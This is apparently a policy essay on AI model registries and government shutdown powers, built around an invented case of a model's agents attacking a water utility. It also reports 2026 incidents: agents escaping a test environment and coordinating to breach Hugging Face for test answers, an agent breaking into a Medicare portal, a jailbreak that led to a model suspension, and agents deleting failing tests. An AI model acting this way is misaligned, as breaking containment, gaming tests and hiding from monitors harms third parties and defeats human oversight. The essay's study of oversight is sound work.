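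Public registers of government algorithms have done worse, as the half-empty Dutch and Finnish ones showed. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, yet it held only 33 records in January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). New York City's rule on hiring software is closer to AI developers' situation because it applies to private employers. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found that 18 had posted the required audit. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered.

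A frontier registry has some advantages over all of these. It would cover a few dozen companies rather than thousands of sponsors, so an official could phone each one. Most of them have compliance staff, as do the large drug firms that did relatively well. Thresholds in FLOP also leave less room for argument than New York's definition of hiring software.

The comparison with trials does not hold for secret models. The journals' demand worked because researchers want to publish their trials, but a company that keeps a model for its own research needs nothing from a publisher or a customer. It does need chips, so a cloud provider could ask for a registration number before starting a very large job, as the journals did before publishing a paper. Companies with their own data centers would escape this check unless chip sellers or power companies had a similar duty.

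The trial figures also support an early, brief notice. DeVito and colleagues could count overdue results because each trial already had an entry with a completion date. If Larkfield files a two-line notice before training and then doesn't report first internal use, the registry will show that an update is missing.

### Penalties

A fine deters a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is large compared with what the company gains by hiding the model. Training Heron takes about 83 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, which costs roughly $170 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.6% of that cost. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement would total $90,000 over Heron's 90 days of internal use.

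Daily fines can add up to a more serious penalty. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, or $180 million over 90 days, which is about as much as the training cost. But if the company expected only a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected fine would fall to $45 million. Better detection would deter the company as effectively as a bigger fine, and the government would also learn about the model. Europe's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, but would be only €15 million for a rich startup that had sold little.

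Heavy fines can discourage a company from reporting its own mistake. If Larkfield realizes in July that it should have filed in March, a fine for every day since then would give it a reason to keep quiet. A law could set a small fine for companies that volunteer a late filing and a much larger one for those whose missing filings are uncovered by investigators. Officials would also have to impose the fines sometimes, which for years they failed to do when clinical trials broke reporting rules.

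### Foreign developers and training runs abroad

A foreign developer that wants to sell its model in a country has a reason to register there, because the government can block its sales. The EU already applies its rules to any company that places a model on its market, wherever the training took place. A company that sells nothing in the country has little reason to register, because it has no sales to block and the government may be unable to collect a fine.

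Domestic companies could also move a training run overseas to avoid declaring it. A legislature can make this harder by applying the duty to the company and its affiliates wherever they train, so that a developer must declare a run in Norway as it would one in Nevada. Investigators at home could still examine the company's accounts and question its staff.

A government depends on indirect evidence to learn about a foreign company that trains models abroad and sells nothing locally. Satellite images show large data centers and their cooling equipment, which analysts can use to estimate the power supply and then the number of chips. Export records show where sellers shipped the chips, although smuggling and domestic chip production make the records less reliable. These sources can show that a site could train a frontier model, but not whether it is doing so. A developer that spreads a training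 run over several sites is harder to detect.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Secretary investigate outside the United States where the law allows, but American investigators would usually need the host government's permission. An allied government with its own registry could check whether the site's owner had declared a run and ask for the logs if the owner hadn't. Even a cooperative Chinese official might have no registry entry to check for a model used only in-house in China.

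## What officials must know before they can order a shutdown

In another invented case, a water utility calls the registry office at 2 a.m. on Saturday, August 14, 2027. Something is trying passwords on its control system far faster than a person could type, and the utility's engineers have traced the traffic to a cloud provider's data center in Ohio. The provider says the customer is Larkfield AI. Larkfield's staff have been using the company's Heron model for five weeks, and its release is almost two months away. The official on duty suspects that Heron's agents are responsible. She has to take the steps below in roughly this order, and she can't count on anyone at Larkfield being awake.

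### The facts behind each step

| Step | Fact needed | Can officials get it during the emergency? | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the danger | What the model is doing now, and what it can do | Logs, yes; new tests take weeks | Logs in hours; test results at the next major update |
| Identify the model | Which versions are in use and how to tell them apart | Only if the developer answers | Days |
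| Find the copies | Every site and account that stores or runs the weights | Partly, if officials know which cloud providers to ask | About an hour |
| Reach someone who can act | Direct numbers for people allowed to stop the model | Rarely at night | At any staff change |
| Choose the mildest sufficient measure | Which controls work, and how long each takes | No, because someone must have built and tried them | At each major software change |
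| Foresee what depends on the model | Users and systems that would fail, and their backups | Partly | Weeks |
| Confirm compliance | Job and network records from someone other than the developer | Yes, if logging was on | Minutes |
| Decide when to lift the order | What the developer must fix, and who will check | Yes | When investigators learn more |

The official is lucky that the utility called, because SB 53's deadlines could have let Larkfield's own report come a day or even two weeks later. Developers also disagree with regulators about what they have to report, or aren't sure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site for sharing code, and suggests that unclear rules may be part of the reason. When a report arrives, the registry helps the official judge it. It shows that Heron broke into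 14 of 20 practice networks, so an attack on a utility is plausible. Without the registry, she would have to ask Larkfield whether its model could do this, at a time when the company would most want the answer to be no.

The utility can see the network addresses and times of the login attempts but not the name of any model behind them. The attempts could come from Heron, an older Larkfield model or a thief using Larkfield's account. Larkfield can find out which by matching them against its agents' logs. This takes minutes if someone who understands the logs has them open, and much longer if that person can't be reached.

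The locations of a model's copies go out of date fastest. Heron has 2 trillion parameters, and at two bytes each its weights fill 4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 53 minutes. A list of copies that was right at midnight may therefore be wrong by 1 a.m., and no filing schedule can keep it current. Officials can keep on file which providers hold the model and under which account numbers, because those details change more slowly. In an emergency, each provider can look up the machines those accounts are running.

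The person who answers the phone must have the authority to stop the model, and a press officer or company lawyer usually doesn't have it. If nobody at Larkfield answers, a cloud provider can halt the jobs itself, but its night staff will reasonably want proof that the caller is an official and not a rival or a prankster. The government and the provider have to agree beforehand on what that proof will be.

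The best measure depends on the danger. Cutting the agents' internet access would stop an attack on a utility and leave their logs intact. It would not stop an employee from asking Heron how to culture a virus. The remedy there is to close the employee's account or block the subject. A full shutdown is the obvious choice when nobody knows which copy is responsible, though it may also be the slowest measure.

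The developer of a public model knows who its customers are but often not what they use the model for. No customers depend on Heron yet, but Larkfield itself may. For example, if Heron's agents monitor the company's network for intruders, stopping them outside working hours would leave nobody watching it.

Larkfield's word that it has complied isn't enough, because its engineers could be mistaken or lying. The cloud providers' job records are better evidence. Electricity meters provide a rough check, since 12,000 H100 chips draw about 17 megawatts when busy and a shutdown should visibly reduce that load. But the load will barely fall if Larkfield gives the chips other work.

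### A one-page emergency sheet

Officials can't gather the contacts, the list of providers or the tested controls in the middle of the night, so these have to be on file beforehand. The sheet below combines a few entries from the ordinary record with what the duty officer needs in the first hour. In July, Larkfield's record named one cloud provider. The company has since added a second, and the sheet is current as of August 13.

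| Item | Entry for Heron | When to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Model and versions | Heron, no. 2027-031. Heron-S for all staff; Heron-H, without refusals, for 12 researchers | Before each new version |
| Developer | Duty engineer and deputy, both allowed to stop every job; address for serving legal orders | Test call every month |
| Running copies | Provider A, Ohio: Heron-S on 8,000 chips. Provider B, Oregon: Heron-S and Heron-H on 4,000 chips | On the day of any change |
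| Stored copies | Larkfield's own vault; one backup at each provider | Before anyone makes another |
| Cloud providers | Night desk, account number and agreed password for each | Test call every month |
| Available measures | Cut internet access, 5 minutes; stop Heron-H, 10 minutes; stop all copies, 40 minutes | Drill every three months |
| Dependent systems | Larkfield's intrusion monitoring, which can switch to an older model in 15 minutes; no outside customers | Every month |
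| Models built from Heron | One small model trained on Heron's outputs, for sorting data | Before first use |
| Proof of compliance | Job and network logs from both providers, kept for 90 days | At each drill |
| Conditions for restarting | Blank until there is an order | During the emergency |

With this sheet, the official calls Larkfield's duty engineer and both night desks and has them cut internet access for every Heron agent. If all goes well, they finish by about 2:20. She then asks the utility whether the login attempts have stopped, which lets her test whether Heron is responsible without stopping all 12,000 chips. If the attempts have stopped, Heron is the likely cause, and Larkfield can search its logs while the model stays offline. If they haven't, she has lost very little and can look for another model or a thief.

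If the sheet had still listed only one provider, as the July record did, she would have cut off Ohio and left any agents in Oregon connected. An out-of-date sheet is worse than a blank one in this respect, because she would have thought the shutdown was complete.

Larkfield should keep the detailed inventory, update it automatically, and give the office a way to query it in an emergency. Monthly calls and a quarterly drill place little burden on either side. The drill should stop some real agents, since a procedure that looks sound may fail because one engineer's password has expired. Only duty officers should have the sheet, because it would also show thieves where to look. They need a printed copy, because the same attack might take down the office's network.

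### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Legislators have paid more attention to the ability to shut models down than to the information officials would need to order a shutdown. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to build the capability for a prompt full shutdown before they began training a covered model, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The later SB 53 doesn't require developers to have the technical ability to shut a model down, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

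The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would create such a requirement nationally. A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would have to consider also requiring milder measures, including slowing the model, giving it fewer chips, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu explains that the company, not the government, would carry out any order. Officials would therefore need the phone numbers on the sheet to reach the company.

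The bill applies only if the computing power used to develop the model is worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Heron meets this test, at roughly $170 million. The company must also operate such technology, offer it to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If Larkfield is a startup that has sold nothing, the bill does not cover it, and Heron could run without an off switch.

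A company that sells one large model and keeps another for itself is a harder case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. The text supports a wider reading, because the duty to keep an off switch applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology mentions only the cost of computing. A company that qualifies through its public models would then need a switch for its internal ones as well. The narrow reading also has an odd result, because if each model had to earn $500 million in the previous calendar year, a model launched this year would be exempt until next January at the earliest, even with millions of users. I think the wider reading is better, but a company could contest it during an emergency. Homeland Security could settle the point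 in advance, because the bill lets it revise both definitions by rule every year.

An emergency order requires a "covered incident" that has already occurred. It can be any of these:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment of the model's abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
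- a loss of control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

Only one of these requires harm, so the official could act on the attack on the utility before the water stopped, but she couldn't act on a prediction, however good.

None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Testers try to provoke such behavior, and developers would test less if they risked a shutdown every time the testers succeeded. But the exclusion could also cover a test that escapes the developer's control. Heron's agents might have attacked the utility while trying to complete a hacking exercise, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anadolu concludes that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, would not necessarily have triggered it. The bill can also be read as covering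 the breach, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent inside another company's servers has left that environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the phrase covers its test.

The exclusion also rules out the evidence that officials are most likely to have about an unreleased model. If government testers saw Heron hide its abilities from a monitor, Homeland Security could not use that finding as the incident that justifies an order. It would have to wait until Heron did the same thing in ordinary use. It would help to end the exclusion as soon as a model affects any system outside the test, and to let a serious test result justify a milder measure, such as keeping the model offline, but not a full shutdown.

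Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would then preserve the weights and logs, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check by audit, inspection or similar means. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't require the Secretary to state what would end it.

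Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. But a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Larkfield could argue that the failure of a switch on August 14 was not a violation if the switch worked by September 13.

According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in committee in late November, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

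### How the other proposals differ

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as SB 53. An attack on a city's water supply might meet this test, but one on a payroll company probably wouldn't. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes it for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events.

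The bill comes close to requiring the facts on the emergency sheet. Every order must name the developer and the model, describe the dangerous conduct, set a timeline and state what would end the order. An order binds the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows of it and takes part in the forbidden activity. Provider B in Oregon would be bound once somebody told it about the order, so officials must know that it exists. An order against Heron would also cover fine-tuned or compressed versions of it. It would cover models trained on Heron's outputs only if Larkfield developed them after receiving the order. The small data-sorting model already existed, so the Secretary would have to name it separately, and she could do that only if it was on the sheet.

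Under the same bill, large developers must register with the Commerce Department, which publishes the list. Like New York's list, it covers companies rather than models. Developers must register only if they have at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The department could therefore issue an emergency order to a smaller developer it had no prior record of.

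Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill's harm thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline of November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and would let the government block models it considers unsafe.

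California's expert panel would have developers demonstrate that they can shut their models down. CalMatters reports that the state could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. According to the governor's announcement, carried by Random Lengths News, someone must also verify the companies' containment plans, which addresses the risk that a shutdown switch might not work in practice. Letting the company act first has little downside if the official can reach it, and a deadline of ten or twenty minutes would deal with a company that doesn't answer. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

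Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19. It would give the federal government "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the plan as a minimum that states could exceed. The sponsors are still taking advice on the wording.

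| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | Does it cover a model used only internally? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident has occurred | Arguably, if the company sells other large models | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | Probably, since it mentions internal use | For the judge |
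| California panel | State officials | An emergency that the company won't contain | For legislators to settle | For legislators to settle |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Bill text to come | Bill text to come |

Of these places, only the European Union has a power already in force, which lets the European Commission make a company restrict or recall a model. But the AI Act probably doesn't reach models kept off the EU market, so the Commission would have nothing to recall if Heron ran only in Ohio and Oregon for an American company's staff.

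### Powers that already exist in the United States

President Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate and suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Officials facing an emergency in the next year or two may have to rely on those authorities. The fullest survey of them is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024). It concluded that existing law couldn't support a complete system of tracking and licensing, but found several powers that could support parts of one.

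Export controls are the only power officials have used to take a model offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone only because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. A similar order would do little about Heron, because Larkfield knows its employees' nationalities and could comply by locking out the foreign ones while American engineers kept the agents running.

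The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defense. President Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers report on their models. The Act is the best existing basis for collecting emergency sheets, though not for acting on them. Critics said the law concerns production, not restriction, but Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally doubtful. A more practical weakness is that Congress must keep renewing the law, and the version they examined was due to expire in September 2025.

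The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows broad sanctions during a declared emergency, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad, which is hard to argue when an American company's own agents malfunction. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is closer to a shutdown power. It allows the government to seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would use it. A court might well question whether Congress meant the 1934 law to cover data centers, and its ruling would come too late to help the utility.

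Officials can also call the company, as they did with GPT-5.6. On August 14 a call might be enough, since Larkfield does not want a city poisoned. But an informal request produces no written finding and gives a cloud provider no legal protection for cutting off a paying customer.

The FRONTIER Act would end most of this improvising. It would be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still get around the Act by citing another reason for the restriction, such as foreign access.

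### Objections to a shutdown power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the last question unclear. Coding agents sometimes delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, and an agent that does so is arguably pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Read literally, the bill would let the government intervene. Its proportionality requirement would rule out a shutdown over a deleted test, but a company would prefer not to depend on that requirement alone. Legislators could base the power to intervene on effects, such as an agent gaining access to someone else's computers or disabling a monitor. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of catastrophe is clearer but may be too high, since officials might have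 to let a serious attack continue because it wasn't yet catastrophic.

An administration could also abuse the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it "the catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The worry applies to any president, because the power to shut down a company's main product for a week would let an administration win most disputes with that company. The June 2026 order showed that governments can already order a shutdown without a new law and with fewer safeguards. Defenders of the AI Kill Switch Act can cite that order, but it supports only a law that also prevents such improvised orders, which the Act doesn't do.

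Safeguards against misuse can slow a shutdown order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company gets a hearing at which the government must justify the order, and a provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. But until a final order replaces it, a court can suspend the provisional order only on a constitutional claim. Anthropic's draft involves a judge from the start, which protects the company better but might take hours that the utility doesn't have. An order could instead take effect immediately and lapse after three days unless a judge confirmed it. Officials could then act quickly, and a politically motivated order would keep a company offline for three days rather than up to 45.

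FindLaw questions whether anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that had already escaped. No order can stop a copy that officials can't find. The bills are more useful earlier, when an agent is misbehaving on computers that its developer still controls, as Heron's agents are. But a legislature would make things worse if it passed a kill switch law and then became less careful about theft, testing and monitoring. Regular drills, with the failures reported, would at least show officials how far they can trust the switch.

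The most concrete objection to shutdowns is that they harm people who rely on the model. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using one of the two Anthropic models that went offline in June. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, adds that buyers will now hesitate to build the best American models into critical work, or will pay to spread the work across several suppliers. This lowers productivity, as she says, but a hospital that can switch suppliers is also protected when a model fails for ordinary reasons, and an official can act faster against a model that nobody's life depends on.

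Maldonado would have the government tell the company about the problem in confidence, give it a fixed time to make repairs, and then escalate in steps. This is good practice for a weakness that someone might exploit next month but too slow for an attack already in progress, so a law needs a separate track for each. She also wants written notice, a standard of evidence and a way to appeal, all of which were missing in June. On August 14, most of the written reasons could follow the first order within a day, provided the order expires if they don't.

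These objections are weak when the order would briefly stop a model that only its developer uses. No hospital depends on Heron, and Larkfield would lose a night's work if the order were mistaken. Officials should therefore be more willing to act early on unreleased models. Unfortunately, the AI Kill Switch Act is least clear about those models.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

Everything so far assumes that a few known companies hold the weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download a copy, and no government can get the copies back. An order can make the developer take down its own page and stop law-abiding cloud providers from hosting the model, but people with their own hardware or in countries that ignore the order can keep running it. Governments face the same problem with stolen weights. In either case, officials can only warn likely victims, help them fix their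 software, and pursue the people who misuse the model.

Once a model's weights are published, the rows for running and stored copies on the emergency sheet would permanently have to read "unknown". The last chance to act is therefore before publication, as Maldonado argues, and she would have any testing requirement for open models apply then. A registry can support this by requiring developers to give notice some weeks before publishing a frontier model's weights, even if they have already filed everything else.

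Maldonado also says that before restricting a closed model, the government should show that the same ability isn't already available in open or foreign systems, because otherwise users will move to a model that nobody can switch off. This argument is good when the danger is what users might ask a model to do, but it doesn't fit Heron, whose agents are attacking a water utility on their own. Stopping them helps the utility even if another model could have done the same.

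## Three cases from 2026: what authorities knew and what they lacked

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night. The department lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 came back for about 100 vetted American institutions, according to Maldonado.

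Officials knew about the models before they acted, and probably before the launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models but was unsuccessful". This suggests that the administration asked before the June 9 launch, though the official may have meant the three days after it. The public had known about an earlier Mythos model since April. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI, but it isn't clear whether CAISI had tested these two models. The review framework that the June 2 executive order called for didn't exist yet.

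The order followed a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. The government thought the jailbreak would let unapproved users access Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and worked on other models already in use. The two sides also disagree about what they told each other. David Sacks reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, while Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result. The government presented its evidence orally, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

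Customers got no warning. Those who could switch quickly to an older Anthropic model lost less, because Opus 4.8 and others stayed online. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, presumably including engineers who could have helped repair the safeguards. Maldonado adds that the shutdown showed foreign buyers that Washington can cut off American AI without notice, which helps Chinese developers of open models. She also warns that companies may share less about their models' weaknesses if disclosure leads to a recall. That would hurt registries, which depend on candid entries.

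One reading of the June episode is that officials didn't know how finely Anthropic could restrict access. They would have learned nothing new from a list of models. An order based on nationality seemed narrow, but it became a worldwide shutdown because the company couldn't check nationality in real time. Anthropic could, however, limit a model to chosen institutions, as it later did with Mythos 5. If officials had known both facts on June 12, they could have immediately asked Anthropic to limit access to a list of vetted institutions, and the American institutions on it would have kept their access.

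This reading has two weaknesses. Officials could have learned about the vetted list from the news, since Anthropic had offered the earlier Mythos model only to selected companies. They may also have wanted both models offline for everyone. Transformer argues that they knew Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all its customers, and that they used export controls because those were available. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which suggests the official wasn't surprised by the order's reach. A page describing Anthropic's access controls would have mattered a great deal if officials had meant to exclude only foreigners, but it would have changed nothing if Transformer is right.

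A comparative test would have been more useful on either account. Testers could have tried the jailbreak on Fable 5 and several rival models to see whether it gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. If it didn't, the order brought no security. If it did, the government could have shown the written finding to Anthropic and, if necessary, a judge. Such a finding would also have helped outsiders judge the government's motives, which Transformer found hard because the government's relations with Anthropic were already poor.

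No registry in force would have supplied the list of access controls or the test. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers report successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards, but only at registration and in a review every six months. On that schedule, a jailbreak that surfaced in the first three days might not have reached the office until December. The emergency sheet in the previous section has a row for available measures, which could show whether a developer can restrict a model by country, account or institution, and how long each restriction takes. The test would still need testers with access to the model and a few days to work.

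### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a difficult hacking test on two models. Officials knew one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, quite well. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit its launch in June, and Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated it. The other was a research model of similar size that only a small number of OpenAI's staff used and the company never meant to release. Agents running on both models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

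The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training get around limits on their internet access | An internal team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
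| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and they shut it down; hacking tests resume on July 7 | OpenAI's security staff, whose leaders don't realize how far the agents are cooperating |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is safe | OpenAI still doesn't suspect its own models |
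| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public |

The FBI was probably the first government body to learn of the attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said the bureau received an alert before OpenAI noticed anything. The European Commission may have been the first to learn of OpenAI's role. The Indian Express reported that the Commission heard from the company before the public did, though this can't have been much earlier, because OpenAI made the connection only on July 20. By July 23 the White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

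OpenAI did not mention telling any government about the research model beforehand in either its first announcement or its August summary. Based on the public evidence, governments learned the model existed about nine days after its agents began breaking into another company. The first description was also misleading. OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" on July 21 and explained a week later that it was an internal research prototype, never intended for release. An official deciding which laws applied could have reached opposite conclusions on those two dates.

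METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, published their own investigation on August 26. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and 700 had joined the attack. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13. That week came after the warning signs of May and June but before OpenAI told anyone, so their investigation can't show what a government knew or could have known.

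California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, learned of the attack when the public did. An official of the state's emergency office told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI, however, calls it "far from clear" whether the California, New York or Illinois law would require one. A reporting requirement would have made little practical difference in July, because California's 15-day deadline, counted from July 20, would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

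The state learned more by investigating. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry in September and then issued a subpoena. His November 16 complaint said OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta says the full extent of the violations is still unknown, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After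 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Listing the research model in a government registry would not have protected Hugging Face, because an official who knew in June only that OpenAI was training another large model would have had no reason to single it out. She could have done more if she had known either that agents had already got around their internet restrictions in late May or that OpenAI was not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An official with the power to require it could have made OpenAI turn the monitors on before the tests resumed on July 7.

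She might not have insisted. OpenAI's own responders had traced the June 27 alert to the hacking test and to agents using an internal service as a message board, and they still let the test go on. They understood the system better than any official would from a summary, so she might well have taken their word for it.

A registry could more easily have shortened the search for the source of the attack. When the two companies shared findings on July 20, Hugging Face said that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. If investigators had seen the name by July 16 and had a duty officer's number for OpenAI, they could have asked the company to check its logs that day. This would have helped Hugging Face little, because it had already contained the attack. But three days' warning might have prevented OpenAI's agents from gaining full control of one of OpenAI's own research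 clusters on July 19.

| Rule or proposal | Would it have told a government about the research model before July? |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No; summaries of internal risks don't have to name models |
| EU AI Act | Probably not; OpenAI didn't intend to put the model on the market |
| June 2026 executive order | No; the scheme is voluntary and depends on a planned handover to partners |
| McKernon and colleagues | No; developers register before public deployment |
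| FRONTIER Act | Not through its register, which lists companies |
| Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule | Probably, if training exceeded 10^26 FLOP |
| One notice before training and one before first internal use | The first notice probably would; the second might not |

The last row shows a weakness of internal use as a trigger. The agents began to misbehave while OpenAI was still training the model, and in July the model was taking a test rather than writing the company's code or doing its research, so OpenAI could have said in good faith that it hadn't started using the model. The notice before training would have covered this case, although it would have contained little beyond a compute figure. A legislature could also define "use" to include any test in which a frontier model with reduced safeguards works on computers connected to the internet, even indirectly.

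Registering models by family would also have obscured a second unreleased model. Some of the agents that took over the research cluster on July 19 came from this model, which belonged to the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing for release, but had different post-training. A family registration would have listed it only as another name under Astra, if at all.

OpenAI also had trouble finding all the copies of its model. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked away its weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Then it found another checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on July 29. If a government had ordered a shutdown on July 23, OpenAI could have honestly confirmed that it had complied while a copy was still available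 to run. An automatically updated inventory would have helped the company even before a regulator had any use for it.

### The Medicare portal breach

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicines in Australia. On June 18 in the United States, early on June 19 in Australia, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance program. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI kept for internal use and that did not have all the safeguards of its public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

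Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents, released to parliament in November, that show how the Australian government learned of the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. On September 10, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After a weekend and some testing, they confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

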